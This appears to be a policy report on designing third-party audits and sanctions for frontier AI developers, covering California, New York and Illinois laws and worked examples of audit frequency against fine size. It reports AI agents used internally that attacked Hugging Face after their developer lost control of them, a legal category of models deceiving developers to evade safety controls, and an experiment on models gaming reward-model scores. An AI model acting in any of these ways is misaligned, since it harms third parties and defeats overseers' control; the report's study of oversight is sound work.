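# Designing third-party audits and sanctions for frontier AI developers

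## What gets audited and what can be punished

A third-party audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) company is an independent check of the company's claims, systems and practices against a standard, using non-public information. Accounting firms do comparable work on corporate accounts, and testing laboratories on consumer products. In AI, the idea mostly concerns the few companies that build the most capable models, since they know far more than outsiders about what those models can do and how well the safeguards work. A sanction is any loss that a government or court imposes for a violation: a fine, an order to stop, the loss of a license or market access, or liability in court.

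A company can ignore an audit if no sanction backs it up. Without audits, sanctions threaten only the violations that come to light in some other way, such as through an insider or a victim. Most of the law in this area is very new. California passed its statute on advanced AI in September 2025, New York followed in December, and Illinois in July 2026. Together the three statutes amount to a de facto national standard for the United States, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq.

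### Frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how to audit frontier AI developers, defines a general-purpose system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best in existence. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a system or substantially extends one. The threshold depends on the best current performance, so it rises as the technology improves.

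Lawmakers chose to define frontier models by training compute, which is easier to put in a statute. In California, New York and Illinois, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or elementary arithmetic steps. The European Union's heaviest duties begin at a tenth of that. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also considers the developer's size. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the law's main duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

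Estimates of how many developers that covers differ. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number at five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, found only three models over the threshold in May 2026, from two developers, OpenAI and xAI. CSIS used outside estimates of training compute, which probably explains much of the gap. A developer's own compute figure can therefore determine whether the law applies to it, which is a good reason to have someone check that figure.

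### The duties an auditor can check

CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and found much the same duties in all of them. The central one is to write and publish a safety framework, the developer's own rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. SB 53 calls these risks "catastrophic", which Brookings describes as outcomes that could kill more than fifty people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. The developer must then follow its framework, and Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, which reproduces the penalty section of SB 53, lists failure to do so among the punishable acts. This is the easiest duty to picture an auditor checking. If the framework requires a test before every release, the auditor can ask for the test's date and results and the name of whoever approved the release.

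Testing is itself a duty. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments before it releases a new frontier model. Models can also do harm before release, during training or internal use, so the law also requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months by default. Amendments removed the internal assessments from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential, according to a California Assembly analysis.

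In July 2026, agents running on experimental models that OpenAI was using internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, alleges that the company deliberately leaves safeguards off such models while it trains and tests them. An audit confined to released products would have missed both the attack and the alleged practice.

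Developers must also guard their model weights, the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Anyone who copies the weights has, for most purposes, copied the model. An auditor would check who can access the files and might hire specialists to try to break in.

Finally, developers must report serious incidents truthfully. SB 53 gives them 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include unauthorized access to weights and cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around safety controls. According to the California Assembly's analysis, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, and exempted misstatements made reasonably and in good faith. An auditor who finds a false report must therefore determine what the company knew when it filed the report,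 which is much harder than establishing that the report was false.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

People in the field use these three words loosely, but the differences affect what we can say a company has passed. Brundage and colleagues distinguish them as follows.

An evaluation measures or analyzes a property of a model or of the organization that runs it. For example, government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

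Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. In the paper's example, a developer states how much computing power it used for training, and the verifier tries to confirm the figure.

An audit is broader than either and usually contains both. The auditor systematically examines a company's activities, records, technology and claims, then concludes whether the claims are accurate or the company meets the standard. In the yearly audit under the new Illinois law, for example, the auditor must judge whether the developer substantially complies with the act and must assess its internal controls, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

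A company can do well on an evaluation and still fail an audit. Suppose an outside laboratory tests whether a model can help people make biological weapons and finds nothing alarming. That test covers only the model. It does not show whether the company would have held back the release had the result been bad, whether the version tested was the one eventually shipped, or whether the company was already running a more dangerous model internally. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to examine the whole organization.

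### From rule to punishment

Punishing a developer for breaking a rule requires six things: a standard, access for the auditor, a finding, a report, a regulator's decision, and a sanction. A developer tempted to break the rule will consider all six, because it escapes punishment if any one fails.

The standard has to be precise enough for an auditor to tell whether a developer has violated it. SB 53 leaves each developer to write its own framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls this approach "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government checks the claims. The paper lists the level of detail in the frameworks among the choices California still has to make. This choice matters because if a developer promises only to "consider" risks before release, an auditor has almost no basis for finding a violation.

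Access is currently the most visible problem. Brundage and colleagues found at the start of 2026 that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Developers who grant more access do so through private contracts, and they have considerable influence over the timing, the scope and what the assessor may publish. Governments can also struggle to get information, even though a state with a subpoena has more leverage than an auditor on a private contract. California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September 2026 and sued the company two months later. When he sued, his office said that the extent of the problem was still unknown because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman, however, said that the company had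 engaged constructively with the attorney general and had published technical and independent reports on the attack, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Even an auditor with access may not find a violation, because evidence of it may not exist. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it days later. If a developer's monitoring misses an event, the developer has no record to show an auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make even an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so a clean audit is weak evidence about a model that the developer has since retrained.

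The finding must then reach someone with the power to act on it. Under a private contract, the report may go only to the developer's management. Illinois avoids this by requiring the developer to publish a summary and a redacted report and to send both to the state's attorney general and emergency agency.

A regulator who learns of a problem still has to decide to act. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties in SB 53. If that office is busy or cautious, or prefers to settle, nobody else can collect them.

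Finally, the sanction itself can be too small to work. SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as "large", that is 0.2 percent of revenue. A company could treat a single penalty of that size as a fee, though a prosecutor who can prove many separate violations could ask for more.

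The chances of failure also compound across the six links. If each link held 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about 53 percent of violations (0.9⁶) would end in a sanction. The deterrent effect on a developer is roughly the size of the sanction multiplied by that chance. If one link never holds, the chance is zero, and better auditors or bigger fines elsewhere in the chain won't help.

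Problems can come to light without an auditor. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the victim. Employees can also raise the alarm, and SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against those who disclose catastrophic risks. New York dropped whistleblower protections from the final text of its law, which CSIS considers a missed opportunity. But a tip-off only replaces the auditor's access and finding. Someone must still decide to bring a case, and the penalty must be severe enough to matter to the developer.

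### Kinds of sanction

Fines come in two main designs. SB 53 sets a fixed maximum, which is a smaller burden for companies that earn more. The European Union ties its maximum to company size, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

A court can also order a developer to stop or change a practice. Florida's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction to keep OpenAI from continuing its frontier work without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Losing a few months may well harm a developer competing with rivals more than any fine now on the books. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can restrict a model's access to the European market, which works in a similar way.

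California's suit seeks to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices the state considers unlawful. In principle, this removes the gain from a violation, however large. But a court would have to work out how much of a company's profit came from skipping a safeguard, and it's hard to see how it could do that with much precision.

Developers can also face liability for harm already done. SB 53 gives private parties no right to sue over a developer's failure to comply, but suits under other bodies of law remain possible, and at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harms they attribute to ChatGPT. To hold auditors to account as well, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke their accreditation.

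### Kinds of auditor

The developer may hire the auditor itself, the model Illinois has chosen. The auditor there must have expertise in frontier safety and no financial conflict of interest. But its next contract may depend on the client's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues suggest protections that include disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between the companies and the audit firms. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

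Alternatively, the state can license auditors. California enacted such a system in September 2026. Auditors must register, and they can choose to seek a state credential as "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), a higher tier. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes both tiers. Licensing determines who is qualified to audit but doesn't by itself determine who pays them.

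Governments can also audit models themselves. The European Commission now has the power to evaluate models, and in the United States the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models before release under agreements with five developers. A public body doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it may struggle to hire enough people who understand the technology. Brundage and colleagues would rather not rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes an open letter to EU leaders that criticizes Europe for basing its most demanding duties on what developers declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims.

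### The position in late 2026

As of late November 2026, no American state has a mandatory audit in effect. Illinois will require audits from January 2028. Starting in 2029, California will bar unregistered auditors, although an executive order has moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Audits remain optional for developers in both California and New York. The accord that the heads of the largest AI companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Authorities have so far used their penalty powers less than the law allows. California's SB 53 has been in force since January, but the caption of the state's suit against OpenAI cites older statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than SB 53's penalty section. The European Commission has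 been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Nearly four months later, Uuk's newsletter reported that the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents.

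## How audit frequency and fines combine: a worked example

A developer deciding whether to break a safety rule can weigh the gain against the expected loss. The economist Gary Becker built a theory of law enforcement on that comparison in 1968, in an essay later reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). Becker looked for the punishment and the chance of conviction that together minimize society's total loss from crime and from fighting it, as Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*.

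### Becker's condition

Let g be the developer's gain from a violation, F the fine, and p the sanction probability, meaning the chance that someone both finds the violation and punishes it. The fine deters the violation when

p × F > g

The left side is the expected penalty. The condition assumes that the developer knows p, cares only about average outcomes, and keeps the gain even if fined. If a court also took back the gain, the fine could be smaller by g.

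A hypothetical company has revenue of $40 billion a year. It would gain $200 million by skipping a required safeguard for a year, partly by saving the cost of the work and partly by releasing a model sooner. The temptation is not extreme, since the gain is less than two days' revenue.

### What each extra audit adds

Suppose one audit has a 30 percent chance of catching a violation that lasts all year, and half of all findings lead to a sanction. With one audit a year, the probability of a sanction, p, is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The break-even fine, at which the expected penalty equals the gain g, is g/p, or about $1.33 billion.

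If audits succeed or fail independently, the chance that two audits both miss is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the chance of detection is 51 percent. For n audits a year, p = 0.5 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ).

| Audits a year | Chance of detection | Sanction probability (p) | Break-even fine | Share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | $1.33 billion | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.255 | $784 million | 2.0% |
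| 4 | 0.76 | 0.38 | $526 million | 1.3% |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.49 | $406 million | 1.0% |

The second audit lowers the break-even fine by about $550 million, while going from four audits to twelve lowers it by only $121 million. Because the regulator acts on only half of all findings, p cannot exceed 0.5 and the break-even fine cannot drop below $400 million, however many audits there are. If the regulator acted on 90 percent of findings, a single audit would give a p of 0.27 and a break-even fine of $741 million, which is lower than the fine needed with two audits at the 50 percent rate. Hiring more lawyers for the regulator might therefore be a cheaper way to deter violations than doubling the audits.

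The formula treats repeated findings of one violation as a single case, which the regulator either pursues or drops. If each finding had an independent chance of leading to a sanction, four audits would give a sanction probability p of 0.48 instead of 0.38.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses similar arithmetic to study audits of machine unlearning, which means removing a person's data from a trained model. In their model, the auditor runs several tests and declares a violation if the company fails any of them. The chance of detection rises with the size of the violation, so sloppy deletion is easier to detect than nearly complete deletion. The example developer here either runs the safeguard or skips it, so a single figure of 30 percent is enough.

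### Audits that share a blind spot

The table depends heavily on the audits being independent. Suppose that every audit uses the same checklist and covers only released models, while the developer skips the safeguard on models it runs internally. A second audit will then miss whatever the first one missed. In the extreme case, the method can only ever detect the same 30 percent of possible violations. Repeating the audit any number of times then leaves the chance of detection at 0.3, p at 0.15, and the break-even fine at $1.33 billion.

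Most real audits probably fall in between. Suppose the audit method cannot detect half of all violations, and each audit has a 60 percent chance of catching each of the others. One audit still finds 30 percent of violations. Four audits find 49 percent, which gives a p of 0.24 and a break-even fine of $821 million, so they deter slightly less than two independent audits. Lin and colleagues assume independent tests to keep their model tractable, but they acknowledge that tests on the same AI model may make correlated errors, which would make each additional test less valuable.

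A regulator with money for a second audit should usually make it a different kind from the first. If the first team read the test reports, the second could examine computer logs or interview the engineers. Changing the audit firm helps only if the new firm examines different evidence. Neither change helps if an auditor sees a violation and leaves it out of the report, a problem found in audits of polluting factories in Gujarat.

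### The case for rare audits and enormous fines

Becker's condition depends only on the product of p and F, so a regulator can offset a lower p with a higher F. Frequent audits therefore seem wasteful, because they take skilled people and time, while a larger fine costs hardly more to impose than a smaller one.

Suppose an audit costs $3 million, so four a year cost $12 million. If the regulator instead audited at random, once every ten years on average, the yearly cost would fall to $300,000. The probability of a sanction would fall to 0.015, and the fine would have to be $13.3 billion, a third of the company's annual revenue, to keep the same deterrence. A regulator that followed this reasoning to its limit would run almost no audits and set a fine that would ruin the company.

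Statutes cap fines, and no company can pay more than it has. That second limit matters even more when the fine is supposed to match the harm. A maximum fine means that p must have a minimum. If the most the example developer could lose were $1 billion, p would have to be at least 0.2, and one audit a year would not be enough.

Delay also weakens large fines. The developer gets its $200 million right away, but a contested fine might take five years to collect. A developer that discounts future money at 10 percent a year would treat a $1.33 billion fine in five years as a loss of about $828 million today. The fine would have to be about $2.15 billion to deter that developer. The executives who approved the violation may also have left by then. Frequent audits help somewhat, because they find violations sooner.

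Courts and regulators may balk at an extreme fine. A judge who thinks $13.3 billion is absurd for one skipped safeguard may look for a reason not to impose it, in which case p falls as F rises. If doubling the fine halves the share of findings that end in a sanction, the expected penalty stays the same. Experience with European data protection law suggests that enforcement can be very lenient. Lin and colleagues cite figures showing that only 1.3 percent of investigations by the EU's data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 resulted in fines, many of which were later cut substantially. Many of those investigations presumably found no violation, and the figures don't show that the size of the possible fines caused the leniency, but they do suggest that a 50 percent chance of a sanction after a finding may be too high an estimate.

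Severe punishment can also harm the punisher. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models an organization, such as a hospital, that audits its employees' access to private records. In the model, high fines hurt the hospital too, since frightened staff may work less well. Similarly, a government that bankrupted a major AI developer would lose some of the company's tax payments and useful products, and it knows this when it sets the fine.

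### False findings against honest developers

The calculations so far assume that auditors never accuse a compliant developer. But many safety frameworks are vague, so an auditor could easily read a requirement more strictly than the developer did.

Suppose that each audit has a 2 percent chance of producing a false finding, and that half of false findings lead to a fine. A compliant developer then has a 1 percent chance of paying the fine under a yearly audit. Complying now reduces the risk of a fine from 15 percent to 1 percent rather than zero, so the condition becomes (0.15 − 0.01) × F > g, and the break-even fine rises from $1.33 billion to $1.43 billion.

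Frequent audits produce more false findings as well as more true ones. With four audits a year, the chance of at least one false finding is 7.8 percent, the chance of a wrongful sanction is 3.9 percent, and the break-even fine is $586 million. At the break-even fine for each schedule, a compliant developer should expect to lose about $14 million a year under one audit and $23 million under four. But the wrongful fine it might face is smaller under four audits, at $586 million instead of $1.43 billion. Which schedule is better for compliant developers depends on how much worse a large, rare wrongful fine is than a smaller, more frequent one.

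*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, September 2026) models the trade-off between audit frequency and fines. An institution such as a lender scores applicants, who can improve their scores honestly or by faking information. The institution chooses how often to check and how heavily to punish. In one example, an applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2, plus a penalty of 2 if caught. If the lender detects 5 percent of fakes, the expected cost of misreporting is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant cheats. If it detects 40 percent, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

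Applicants respond only to the product of detection and penalty, as Becker's condition implies. But some combinations with the same product can be much worse for society than others. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that audits wrongly flag honest applicants in proportion to how intensively the lender checks, and that the harm of a wrongful penalty rises faster than the penalty. Under these assumptions, an institution that ignores the harm to honest applicants chooses the heaviest penalty allowed and the least detection that still deters. A planner who counts that harm audits more and sets a lower penalty.

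If the harm grows with the square of the penalty, the planner's best penalty is

√(2(qα + c) / (κqα))

where q is the share of honest applicants, α is the rate of false flags relative to true ones, c is the cost of detection and κ is the weight on wrongful harm. The gain from cheating doesn't appear. When cheating becomes more profitable, the planner should therefore raise detection and leave the penalty alone. If skipping the safeguard became worth $400 million to the example developer, this rule would call for doubling p, which would take three audits a year instead of one.

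More auditing isn't always better in this model either. Once the expected penalty is high enough to stop cheating, further checks catch no additional cheats and only produce more false accusations. With enough checking, qualified applicants stop applying. In AI, the nearest equivalent might be a careful developer that withholds its products from a state where a wrongful fine seems too likely.

The argument against severe penalties in this example depends on audits sometimes making false accusations. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study a model in which audits never wrongly accuse anyone and the auditing body commits to its audit rates in advance. They prove that heavier penalties and cheaper audits can then only help the auditing body and society. A regulator should find out how often its auditors make false accusations before relying on large fines.

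### An experiment that held the expected fine constant

Becker's condition implies that a 2 percent chance of a fine of 50 deters as much as a 20 percent chance of a fine of 5. In October 2026, Wang, Du and colleagues tested this prediction on language models in training (*Rent-Seeking Language Models*, 2026).

Developers often train a language model by having a second model, called a reward model, score its answers. The language model's answers then tend to drift toward whatever scores well, including features that don't improve them. Wang and colleagues treated the undeserved part of the score as the violation. They measured it by comparing the score with those from two stronger reward models, which they used as a stand-in for true quality.

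During training, the researchers audited a random share of the answers. An audited answer received the stronger models' score instead of the ordinary one, minus a fine if the two scores differed by more than a tolerance. The researchers paired audit rates of 2, 5 and 20 percent with fines of 50, 20 and 5, respectively, so that rate times fine always equaled 1, and ran each combination three times. Two separate judge models then compared the final answers with answers from before this stage of training.

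Without audits, the final answers won 66.6 percent of the comparisons. Rare audits with severe fines raised this to only 67.2 percent, while frequent audits with mild fines raised it to 71.4 percent. Across all three combinations, each tenfold increase in the audit rate added about 3.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.5. The rare audits still cut the share of the score gain that true quality didn't support from 41 to 20 percent.

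The experiment is weak evidence about how companies would respond to fines. Part of the effect comes from the mechanics of training, where a rare, enormous fine changes the model so much that a few fined answers can dominate a whole training step. Executives, by contrast, can read a fine schedule and change their plans before anyone has paid a fine. The model was also audited far more often than a company would be. Each run used about 307,000 answers, so even the 2 percent rate meant about 6,000 audits. The model had only 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Wang and colleagues make no claim about real regulators. The result is a reason to doubt that equal expected fines always work equally well, but the case for auditing developers frequently has to rest on delay, limits on collection and the other problems with very large fines.

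### When the inspector can choose not to audit

So far, the developer has faced a fixed audit schedule. Without one, a regulator decides each year whether an audit is worth doing, which depends on whether it expects to find anything. Economists call this the inspection game.

Suppose an audit still costs the inspector $3 million, a successful sanction is worth $100 million to it in reputation and future budget, and the fine is $2 billion. If the inspector always audited, the expected penalty would be 0.15 × $2 billion = $300 million, and the developer would comply. The inspector would then be paying for audits that find nothing, so it would stop. The developer would notice and start violating, which would make audits worthwhile again, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

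In the stable outcome, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably. Each chooses its actions with frequencies that leave the other indifferent between its options.

Let a be the chance of an audit in a given year. The developer is indifferent when a × 0.15 × F = g. If the fine F is $2 billion and g is $200 million, then a = 200/300, which means an audit in two years out of three on average.

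Let v be the chance of a violation. The inspector is indifferent about whether to audit when the expected reward equals the cost, so v × 0.15 × $100 million = $3 million. That gives v = 0.2, or a violation one year in five.

Doubling the fine to $4 billion lowers the audit rate to one year in three, which saves the inspector money. It doesn't make anyone safer, because F doesn't appear in the equation for v and the violation rate stays at one in five. At the old audit rate, the higher fine would make the developer comply, so the inspector would find fewer violations and audit less often until breaking the rule became tempting again.

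Dilmé and Garrett (2017) give the general version of this result in *Residual Deterrence*. In their basic game, where an inspection always catches an offense, the violation rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for a conviction. They think it is realistic to assume that inspectors care about convictions, and point out that a prominent ranking of antitrust authorities focuses on successful prosecutions.

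The result holds only if the fine is large enough that a certain audit would deter the developer, which here means more than $1.33 billion. Below that, the developer breaks the rule every year whatever the inspector does. The result also changes if the inspector keeps the fine, because the inspector's reward for a conviction then rises with F. In the example, the violation rate would be 1 percent with a $2 billion fine and 0.5 percent with a $4 billion fine. Dilmé and Garrett note that their model can cover inspectors who want revenue, and mention the police department of Ferguson, Missouri, which wrote tickets to raise money. An AI regulator funded by fines would have a similar reason to report violations that didn't happen.

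In the unlearning model by Lin and colleagues, the auditor values fine revenue and chooses how many tests to run. The company chooses how thoroughly to delete people's data, knowing that better deletion makes its AI model less accurate. A company that fails pays a fine and has to delete the data properly. Here, higher fines do improve compliance, but with diminishing returns, because each further step toward complete deletion reduces accuracy more than the last. In simulations based on a small model that recognizes handwritten digits, compliance improved sharply at first, then leveled off once the fine exceeded about twice the cost of one test.

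Lin and colleagues conclude that very high fines can be counterproductive, since they may impose social costs without a matching gain in compliance. Their results show that the benefit levels off as fines rise, but not that higher fines make compliance worse. The figure of two also shouldn't be applied to AI safety, because it depends on how quickly accuracy falls with deletion in that model, and because the example developer faces an all-or-nothing choice, where a fine has no effect until it reaches the break-even point and then produces full compliance.

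An inspector might also value an audit that finds no violation, for the information it provides. *Dynamic Monitoring* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) finds that an inspector who wants to gather data keeps inspecting, which lowers the violation rate. In the example, if the information from each audit were worth $1 million to the inspector, the net cost of an audit would be $2 million, and the violation rate would fall from 20 to about 13 percent. This motive may be stronger in AI than in more settled industries because AI regulators have much to learn about the systems they oversee.

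### What a schedule fixed by law changes

If a statute requires an audit every year, the inspector no longer decides whether to audit, and the developer cannot count on the inspector losing interest. Becker's condition therefore applies again. With a $2 billion fine, one certain audit a year makes the expected penalty $300 million, which exceeds the $200 million gain from a violation, so the violation rate drops from 20 percent to zero. The audits cost $3 million a year and, if they work, will find no violations, so a legislature should expect someone to propose cutting them.

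Commitment also makes the size of the fine matter again. If the inspector is bound to audit in slightly more than two-thirds of years, chosen at random, a $2 billion fine would deter the developer. With a $4 billion fine, slightly more than one-third of years would be enough. Blocki and colleagues also model an inspector who commits to an audit policy that the other side can observe, and they note that the inspector does better this way than in any equilibrium without commitment.

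Lin and colleagues find that an auditor always does better, by its own measure, when it announces its inspection plan than when it keeps the plan secret. But an auditor that cares enough about its budget will announce fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and companies will delete less thoroughly. A legislature that wants compliance should therefore set the minimum number of audits in law rather than leave that choice to the agency.

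However, a mandatory audit schedule does not raise the share of findings that end in a sanction, which is half in the worked example.

### Fixed dates or surprise visits

A law can set the number of audits without setting their dates. If the dates are announced, the developer can behave well just before the auditors arrive, which hides some violations but not others. A developer that never ran a required test will have no record of it whenever the auditors come, unless someone forges one. But if it switched off a monitoring system for eleven months and turned it back on for the audit, an auditor who checks only the current settings will miss the violation. To catch this kind of violation, the auditor needs either surprise visits or logs that the developer can't alter.

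Surprise has a drawback, which Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) examine in *Relational Enforcement*. They begin with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people after the US aviation regulator had let Boeing certify nearly all of its own work. In their model, a company's effort affects its compliance only gradually. A company that stops trying may remain compliant for a while, and one that has fallen out of compliance tends to stay that way. The inspector can check compliance only by paying for an inspection, and it has no obligation to inspect.

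Such an inspector does best with regular, predictable inspections. If it promised to come at random times and then stayed away, the company couldn't tell whether it was shirking or whether no inspection had come up by chance. If it misses an announced date, the company knows at once that nobody is watching and stops making an effort. The inspector therefore keeps to its schedule to avoid losing its reputation.

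Wagner and Knoepfle also include self-reporting. A company that admits it is out of compliance pays a steady fine and faces no inspections until it reports that it has fixed the problem. The fine for admitting early has to be lower than the penalty for getting caught, or the company would stay quiet and hope to return to compliance before the next inspection.

Random inspections achieve the same compliance at a lower cost if the inspector can commit to a random schedule. To get the benefits of both, Wagner and Knoepfle suggest having one body plan the inspections, another carry them out, and the public able to check the records. For AI developers, a law could set the number of audits and have an independent office draw the dates. Publishing the dates afterward would show whether the audits had taken place, without warning developers beforehand.

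Developers also learn about an inspector from what happens to their rivals. Dilmé and Garrett collect evidence that enforcement against one company can deter others for a time. For instance, paper mills polluted less after the US Environmental Protection Agency fined other mills nearby. Dilmé and Garrett explain this pattern by adding a start-up cost to the inspection game. An idle inspector must hire experts and learn the industry before it can begin, whereas an active one pays only to continue.

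Companies violate less after a conviction. They know that the inspector has been active and think it will probably continue, since restarting later would mean paying the start-up cost again. As time passes without another conviction, they gradually begin to suspect that the inspector has stopped, and violations return to their earlier level. Suppose that starting up costs the inspector in the example an additional $3 million. In a single year, ignoring effects on later years, the violation rate would be 40 percent if the developer knew the inspector had been idle and 20 percent if it knew the inspector had been active.

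By this logic, the first large sanction against an AI developer could make the others more careful for a while, but the effect would fade if no further sanctions followed. A mandatory audit schedule would also help prevent this fading, because it would keep a trained audit team working in years when nobody expected a violation.

### Developers that redesign the violation

A developer punished for one violation may also switch to a slightly different one. A company fined for skipping a test could start running a much weaker test that technically satisfies the rule. The regulator would then have to recognize the new practice as a violation and build a new case.

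Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model this as a repeated game. The regulator commits to a detection technology, and the company decides whether to engage in a harmful practice. If the regulator detects and sanctions the practice, the company can pay to redesign it, and the regulator must then detect it again. Because the sanction has an upper limit, the game can settle in three ways: the company may comply from the start, do harm until it is caught and then stop, or keep redesigning the practice indefinitely.

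Using AI to improve monitoring can lead a company to stop once caught instead of redesigning endlessly, but only if the regulator invests beyond a certain threshold. Below that threshold, better monitoring may produce more cases without reducing harm. The threshold rises if the company uses AI to make its redesigns cheaper, as a frontier developer presumably could.

In the example, four audits a year are less attractive than the table suggests, because the table is calculated as if each sanction ended the violation. If the developer can easily change its practice after each fine, the auditors may have to start over with a method that doesn't yet detect the new version, and their chance of catching it could fall well below 30 percent.

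Jin and colleagues also consider what happens when people have to review each possible violation that an AI monitoring system flags. If there are too few reviewers, false alarms take up time needed for real violations. The system's false-positive rate then matters as much as its ability to detect violations, so a regulator with a fixed budget may do better to hire reviewers than to buy a more sensitive detector.

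## Matching detection and penalties to the harm: a second worked example

The break-even fine, g/p, depends on the developer's gain (g) and the chance of a sanction (p), but not on the harm. At the same chance of a sanction, the break-even fine is the same for a developer that saves $200 million by skipping a check for rude language as for one that saves $200 million by skipping a check for help with biological weapons.

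Let h be the expected harm of a violation: the loss it could cause, multiplied by the amount it adds to the chance of that loss. Suppose that the example developer, by skipping its safeguard, raises the chance of a $100 billion loss by half a percentage point. Then

h = 0.005 × $100 billion = $500 million

Most such violations hurt nobody, since the added risk leads to a disaster in only one case in 200. But the developer imposes the risk every time, and a fine of h/p makes it pay for that risk on average.

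| Sanction probability (p) | Fine that cancels the gain (g/p) | Fine that covers the expected harm (h/p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $800 million | $2 billion |
| 0.75 | $267 million | $667 million |

A $2 billion fine is 5 percent of the developer's yearly revenue. If better detection and enforcement triple p, the regulator can match the expected penalty to the same harm with a fine of less than 2 percent of revenue.

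### Removing the gain or charging for the harm

Either fine discourages the example developer, whose gain is smaller than the expected harm. The choice matters more when the gain is larger than the harm. Suppose a rule requires a month of new tests after every update, and the developer wants to ship a minor update without them. Skipping the tests would gain the developer $50 million and add $10 million of expected harm. Under a fine of h/p, it would ship and accept the risk of the fine, which leaves society $40 million better off if the $50 million is a real benefit. A fine slightly above g/p would deter it from shipping without the tests.

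A harm-based fine therefore suits rules that are sometimes worth breaking. For a rule that nobody should ever break, such as a ban on hiding a dangerous capability from the regulator, the fine has to exceed g/p, however large the gain is.

A developer's gain can also overstate the benefit to society. If $45 million of the $50 million came from customers who would otherwise have bought a similar model from a rival, society would gain $5 million and lose $10 million. The developer would still ship under a fine of h/p. Where competition drives the violation, a regulator would do better to charge the higher of the two fines.

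The regulator also needs accurate figures, and only the developer knows its gain with any accuracy. If the regulator thinks the gain is $200 million but it is really $300 million, an $800 million fine at a p of 0.25 won't deter the developer. The $2 billion fine deters any gain up to $500 million, but setting it requires estimating a very small probability.

A penalty of the full h/p is slightly too high if detection is expensive. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that the best expected penalty in its model equals the harm minus the cost of deterring one more violator. Here audits cost $3 million and the expected harm is $500 million, so the correction is probably small.

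A legal limit on fines matters much more. If fines are capped at $1 billion, p must be at least 0.5 to cover $500 million of expected harm, and even monthly audits didn't quite reach that level. If the expected harm were $1.5 billion, the maximum fine would be too small even if punishment were certain.

### When the disaster costs more than the company has

A court could instead wait for the disaster and order the developer to pay for all of it, but the developer may not have the money. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this affects behavior. Someone with $30,000 has no more to fear from a $100,000 judgment than from a $30,000 one, so they take too little care and take up activities that are too dangerous to be worthwhile. Shavell's example is an electric company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

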